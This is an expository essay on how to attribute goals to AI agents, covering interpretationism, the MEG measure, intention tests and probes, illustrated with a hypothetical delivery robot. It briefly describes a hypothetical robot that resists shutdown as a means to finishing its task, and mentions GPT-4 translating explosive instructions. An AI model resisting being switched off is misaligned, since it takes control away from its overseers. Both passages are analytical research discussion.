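The two robots discussed earlier gave every route the same total score, though one gave speed a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4, and the other gave speed 0.2 and all-round quality 0.8. Both descriptions could also fit every choice that a single robot would make between routes. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, would then make one description the right one.

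### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

*Interpretationism* is the view that an agent has whatever beliefs and goals best explain its behaviour. Dennett, Davidson and Lewis all defended versions of it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses a version in which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. The system needn't be conscious or intelligent, and no part of it has to correspond to a particular goal, so very simple creatures could have goals. Since both descriptions of the robot explain its choices equally well, an interpretationist would say there is no fact about whether its second objective is safety or quality.

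Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, read Dennett as claiming, roughly, that whether a system is a goal-directed agent always depends on an observer. An interpretationist doesn't have to go that far. Whether "it wants speed" predicts the robot's trips is a fact about the robot, and an observer can't change it by preferring another description. The observer's preferences matter more when a simple description gets 5% of the trips wrong and a complicated one gets 1% wrong, because people may disagree about which is the better explanation.

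Wilder's *do llms have beliefs* describes a mathematical view related to this one. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it maximised expected utility under some set of probabilities, which we can call its beliefs. But some agents, possibly including the language models that chose in cycles, aren't coherent enough for the theorem to apply.

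*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) considers both internal representations and dispositions to act. It argues that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation, but is more tentative about whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to explain them.

It is also unclear whose behaviour the goals should explain. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether a language model's mental states would belong to a running copy of the model, a conversation thread or something else. If one model plays a different politician in each of two conversations, one set of goals may explain its behaviour well in the first and another set in the second, while no single set explains both well.

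### Mechanisms and learning history

Realists about internal states think a goal is something inside the agent that helps to cause its behaviour. If the robot's software calculates a speed score and a safety score and then adds them, the first description is right on this view, even though the second predicts the same choices. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes a similar approach, proposing experiments that intervene on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to have a goal.

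Reading an agent's goals from its internals is easy if a programmer has labelled the scores, but a trained network has no labels. Suppose an engineer finds a value in the network that rises on safer routes. If the safer routes in training were also quieter, this value could represent either safety or quiet. The engineer would then face the same ambiguity as an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, argue that looking for beliefs and desires in internal representations is too fragile a method.

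On functional accounts, such as Patrick Butlin's in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), an agent's goals depend instead on its history of learning. On a simple version, the function of a behaviour is whatever effect led the agent to learn it, just as the function of a heart is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise. If training rewarded the robot for avoiding contacts, and it learned to keep away from painted stripes because this reduced contacts, then its goal is to avoid contacts. The history of learning can therefore settle a question that the robot's behaviour in training left open.

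But the answer may not reliably predict what the robot does in a town where the crossings have no stripes. The CoinRun agent raises the same problem, since its training rewarded getting the coin but it learned to run to the right. A defender of the functional account could say that training also favoured running right, but then the training history no longer identifies a single goal.

### How well does a goal predict decisions?

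MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$ than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision between the actions in $A$,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid s, a]}$$

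The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the agent picks the better action. The observer chooses the $\beta$ that predicts best, so an agent that makes mistakes can still get a positive score. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. The best prediction gives each move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

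To apply this to the delivery robot, suppose the park route always takes ten minutes, while the road takes six minutes in light traffic and fourteen in heavy traffic. The robot loses one point per minute, and eight points if it takes the road when children are about. Four kinds of day are equally common:

| Day | Robot's choice | Best for speed | Best for children's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic, no children | Road | Road | Either |
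| Light traffic, children about | Park | Road | Park |
| Heavy traffic, no children | Park | Park | Either |
| Heavy traffic, children about | Park | Park | Park |

Speed alone predicts the robot's choice on three days out of four and scores 0.13. Safety alone scores 0.35, because it predicts the choice with certainty when children are nearby but doesn't help predict it on other days. The robot's actual combination of the two scores the full 0.69.

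However, a robot that lost 80 points for endangering children would get the same score, as would one that kept off the road whenever children were nearby and otherwise took the faster route. MEG measures how well a goal predicts the robot's decisions, but it doesn't distinguish between goals that predict them equally well. It also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A robot that made the opposite choice every day, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational robot, would also score 0.69 for the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could give such an agent a negative score instead.

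MEG can also give a higher score to a narrower goal than the one an agent was trained on. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent in a grid and varied the number of rewarded squares from one to four. As the number rose, the score for the actual reward fell, because doing well became easier and so gave less evidence of a goal. But when they searched a wide class of utility functions, the best score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal of reaching only those nearest squares predicted its moves better than the actual reward did. Similarly, if a robot could leave parcels at any of four doors but always used the nearest, "use that door" might score higher than "use any door".

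Another of their theorems concerns means and ends. Suppose a robot wants to satisfy customers but can influence their satisfaction only through its arrival time. Its decisions will then appear at least as directed towards some goal about arrival time as towards satisfaction. A high score for punctuality therefore doesn't show that the robot values punctuality for its own sake.

### Would the agent adapt?

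*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A system can do something useful by accident without meeting this test. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't change to fit a wider one.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the other 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse has a 70% chance of reaching it by going right and a 30% chance by going left. If someone moved the cheese to the left square for 90% of the trials, these chances would swap. A mouse that wanted cheese and had learned about the change would start going left, but one with a fixed habit of going right would keep going right.

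An experimenter could test the delivery robot's two objectives separately. Making the road slower but no more dangerous would show whether the robot's policy depends on time. Hiring someone to keep children away from the traffic would show whether it depends on danger. In each case, the robot must have a chance to learn about the change before it settles on a policy. These tests can show that the policy depends on both time and danger, but a single change of each kind won't show how the robot weights them.

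By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired its heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems likewise. A policy that no longer learns will generally not adapt to such a change, but training with the change in place would have produced a different policy. A functional account can use this idea, since it also traces a system's goals to the process that made it.

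It is not always clear what counts as a change of policy. Suppose a robot with a fixed program reads hazard reports every morning and uses them to choose its route. We could say that it adapts when the reports change, or that it follows one policy that takes the reports as an input. Kenton and colleagues' method needs someone to decide which variables describe the situation and which describe how the world works. MacDermott and colleagues object to this manual labelling, and to the method's sorting of systems into agents and non-agents without degrees. The labelling also matters for language models, because their weights stay fixed during a conversation but their behaviour can change when a prompt describes a change in the situation.

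### Which outcomes did the agent intend?

An agent's action usually has effects that the agent didn't intend. To separate these from intended effects, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask whether the agent would still choose its action if another action were guaranteed to have the same effect. In one example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. In another, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

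On days when children are about, the delivery robot takes the park route, which scores −10. This table shows what the road would score if it were guaranteed to share some of the park's outcomes:

| Guaranteed outcome on the road | Road's score in light traffic | Road's score in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | −14 | −22 |
| Children are safe | −6 | −14 |
| The trip takes ten minutes | −18 | −18 |
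| Both | −10 | −10 |

In light traffic, guaranteeing the children's safety is enough to make the road at least as good as the park. The robot therefore intends to keep them safe, and the ten-minute trip is a side effect. In heavy traffic, neither guarantee is enough by itself, but the two together make the routes equally good, so Ward and colleagues' full definition counts both outcomes as intended. Under this definition, an agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing all of them would remove its reason for acting, but guaranteeing only some of them would not.

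An observer who tested one outcome at a time in heavy traffic would always see the robot stay in the park, and might wrongly conclude that it cared about neither time nor safety. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten possible outcomes have 1,023 combinations.

The table uses the robot's scores, but Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version for observers who don't know the scores. The observer fixes some outcomes and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this version agrees with the original definition if the agent always adapts optimally and drops its usual policy as soon as another is equally good. A real robot might keep its usual route through the park when the routes tie. The observer could avoid this problem by making the road slightly quicker than the park.

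Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to the CoinRun agent, and the result supported the usual interpretation. The agent still ran to the end of the level when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. They also tested GPT-4, an older language model, by telling it that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 said yes to the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

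The test can go wrong when the observer fixes an outcome by telling the model that it already holds. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added remark made the request look more dangerous. Similarly, telling a delivery robot that the children are safe might make it suspect that someone is trying to get it onto the road.

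This method deliberately includes means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and resists being switched off before it has finished. It intends to stay on, but only because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise. Whether an AI agent resists being switched off may matter a great deal for safety, even if staying on is not one of its final goals.

### No cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

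Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures like MEG can't reveal an agent's goal objectively. One of their objections uses the example of a maze with no cheese. A mouse that wants cheese can't do better by going one way than another, so its behaviour is indistinguishable from wandering at random. They argue that, without some qualification, a behavioural definition would make any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't affect.

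MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are right, but this isn't much of a problem if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. If the park were closed for a month, the delivery robot would have to take the road every day and would score zero for every goal. That wouldn't be evidence that it had stopped caring about children. To get evidence about its goals, the observer needs to watch it when it has a choice.

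The objection about finer goals is more serious. Suppose we describe a goal by listing the conditions the agent wants to bring about, and then add one more. The mouse may want cheese, or it may specifically want cheese today. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether cream cheese would do, or even a legal right to the cheese. If every condition on the longer list has held whenever the mouse got cheese, its behaviour fits both lists equally well.

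One reply is to state a set of candidate goals in advance. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for a single utility function, for a chosen class of them, or for every utility function over chosen variables. Two researchers who agree on the environment, the variables and the candidates should calculate the same score for a policy. To that extent the result is objective, but it doesn't show that the agent's goal is among the candidates. If the only candidates for the delivery robot were speed alone and safety alone, safety would score higher, at 0.35, although the robot cares about both. In this case, the observer could at least tell from the low score that something was missing.

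The observer also cannot include every conceivable goal, because any agent that never acts randomly gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers exclude the agent's own actions from the variables a goal can depend on, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. For the same reason, they think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. Measuring goal-directedness relative to a chosen set of goals therefore makes the observer's assumptions explicit, but the observer still has to justify them.

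Rajcic and Søgaard's third case has two mice that can see what each other does. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The best decision for each mouse depends on how the other decides, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Two delivery robots at a narrow bridge could create a similar problem, because one that stops may be cautious or may have predicted that the other won't give way.

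The mice could have definite goals even if these calculations are too hard to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it's absent. An experimenter could also replace one robot with a machine that follows a simple, known rule. The problem would then involve only one agent, although the experimenter might not learn how the remaining robot would behave with a more sophisticated partner.

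Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching agents in realistic simulations and recording traits such as persistence, instead of trying to measure goals. They accept that existing measures could be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. Both they and MacDermott and colleagues think that the score depends on the model an observer uses, so their disagreement is partly about what to call the result. Simulations have a similar weakness, because someone has to decide which situations to simulate, and Rajcic and Søgaard note that people may use AI agents differently in future.

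### What probes can add

Xu and Rivera combine a behavioural definition with a search for internal evidence. They ask whether a policy is more likely to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward function or from choosing a policy at random:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{near-optimal for a random reward function})}{P(\pi \mid \text{chosen at random})}$$

The delivery robot makes one choice on each of four kinds of day, so it has 16 possible fixed policies, each with a probability of 1/16. Suppose a random reward function gives one value to saving four minutes and another to keeping off the road when children are about, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The robot's policy is best when the first value is positive and the second is larger, which has a probability of 1/8. Dividing this by 1/16 gives $G$ = 2. A policy of always taking the road would score 0, because no such reward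 function makes the road the better choice in both light and heavy traffic. The ratio shows whether a policy looks like the product of some goal, but it doesn't identify the goal.

Xu and Rivera also compare ordinary rewards with *sparse* ones, which an agent receives in only a few situations. They expect sparse rewards to produce more far-sighted policies. To look for a similar difference in language models, they trained versions of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, scoring either every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) or one random token per text. A classifier learned to use the models' internal activity to distinguish the two groups. It also worked on models trained on a second set of maths problems, and it placed models scored on ten tokens between the two groups.

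This is some evidence that how a model is trained leaves a recognisable trace. It is weaker evidence about goals, because predicting one random token doesn't obviously require more foresight than predicting all of them. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that researchers have no settled standard for checking such a classifier.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to identify each network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because networks can achieve the same goal in many ways.

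These probes failed, but other methods might have succeeded. Running the networks on new examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task each had learned. The networks also only sorted data points and didn't choose actions to bring anything about, so it isn't clear that they had goals in the sense that matters for an agent.

Even a perfect probe might not reveal an agent's whole goal if part of that goal lies outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. A probe would find a representation of yellow. To decide whether the mouse is seeking cheese or yellow things, we would have to know more about its training or see how it responded to another yellow object, such as a lemon.

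### When does indeterminacy matter?

Ties between descriptions of the delivery robot differ in what it would take to break them:

| Descriptions that fit equally well | What would break the tie |
|---|---|
| A set of scores, or the same scores doubled | Nothing the robot does |
| Speed and safety, or speed and quality | Removing speed from its objectives |
| A penalty of 8 points for endangering children, or 80 | A flood that makes the park route take an hour |
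| Taking parcels to the flat, or to the customer | Meeting the customer in the lobby |

The first tie does not affect predictions, so we can use either set of scores, just as we can measure a room's temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The tie between safety and quality does not affect predictions of the robot's routes as long as nobody alters the robot. If an engineer removed speed from its objectives, the two descriptions would predict different routes. A realist would say that the difference was already in the robot's mechanism before the change. An interpretationist could agree, if the behaviour that goals have to explain includes what the robot would do after such a change. The two would then disagree much less than it first seemed. But if only the choices of the unaltered robot count, the interpretationist has to say that the change gave the robot a more definite goal.

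The size of the penalty affects predictions even if nobody alters the robot. When children are about and traffic is light, a robot with a penalty of 8 points would take the road and lose 14 points, rather than go through the flooded park and lose 60. A robot with a penalty of 80 would go through the park. An observer who had only seen ordinary days would lack the evidence to tell which robot they had, but there may still be a definite fact about the size of the penalty.

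The customer in the lobby is a harder case. If the robot has never met a customer on the way to a flat, its training and mechanism may not favour either description of its goal. It will still do something when the customer holds out a hand for the parcel. It may hand the parcel over, carry on upstairs, or drive in circles between the two. So there can be a fact about what the robot will do even if there was no fact about which goal it had. An observer who picks one description because it sounds natural will make a confident prediction with no good basis. It would be safer to keep both descriptions and rely on them only where they agree, such as that the robot won't take the parcel back to the depot.
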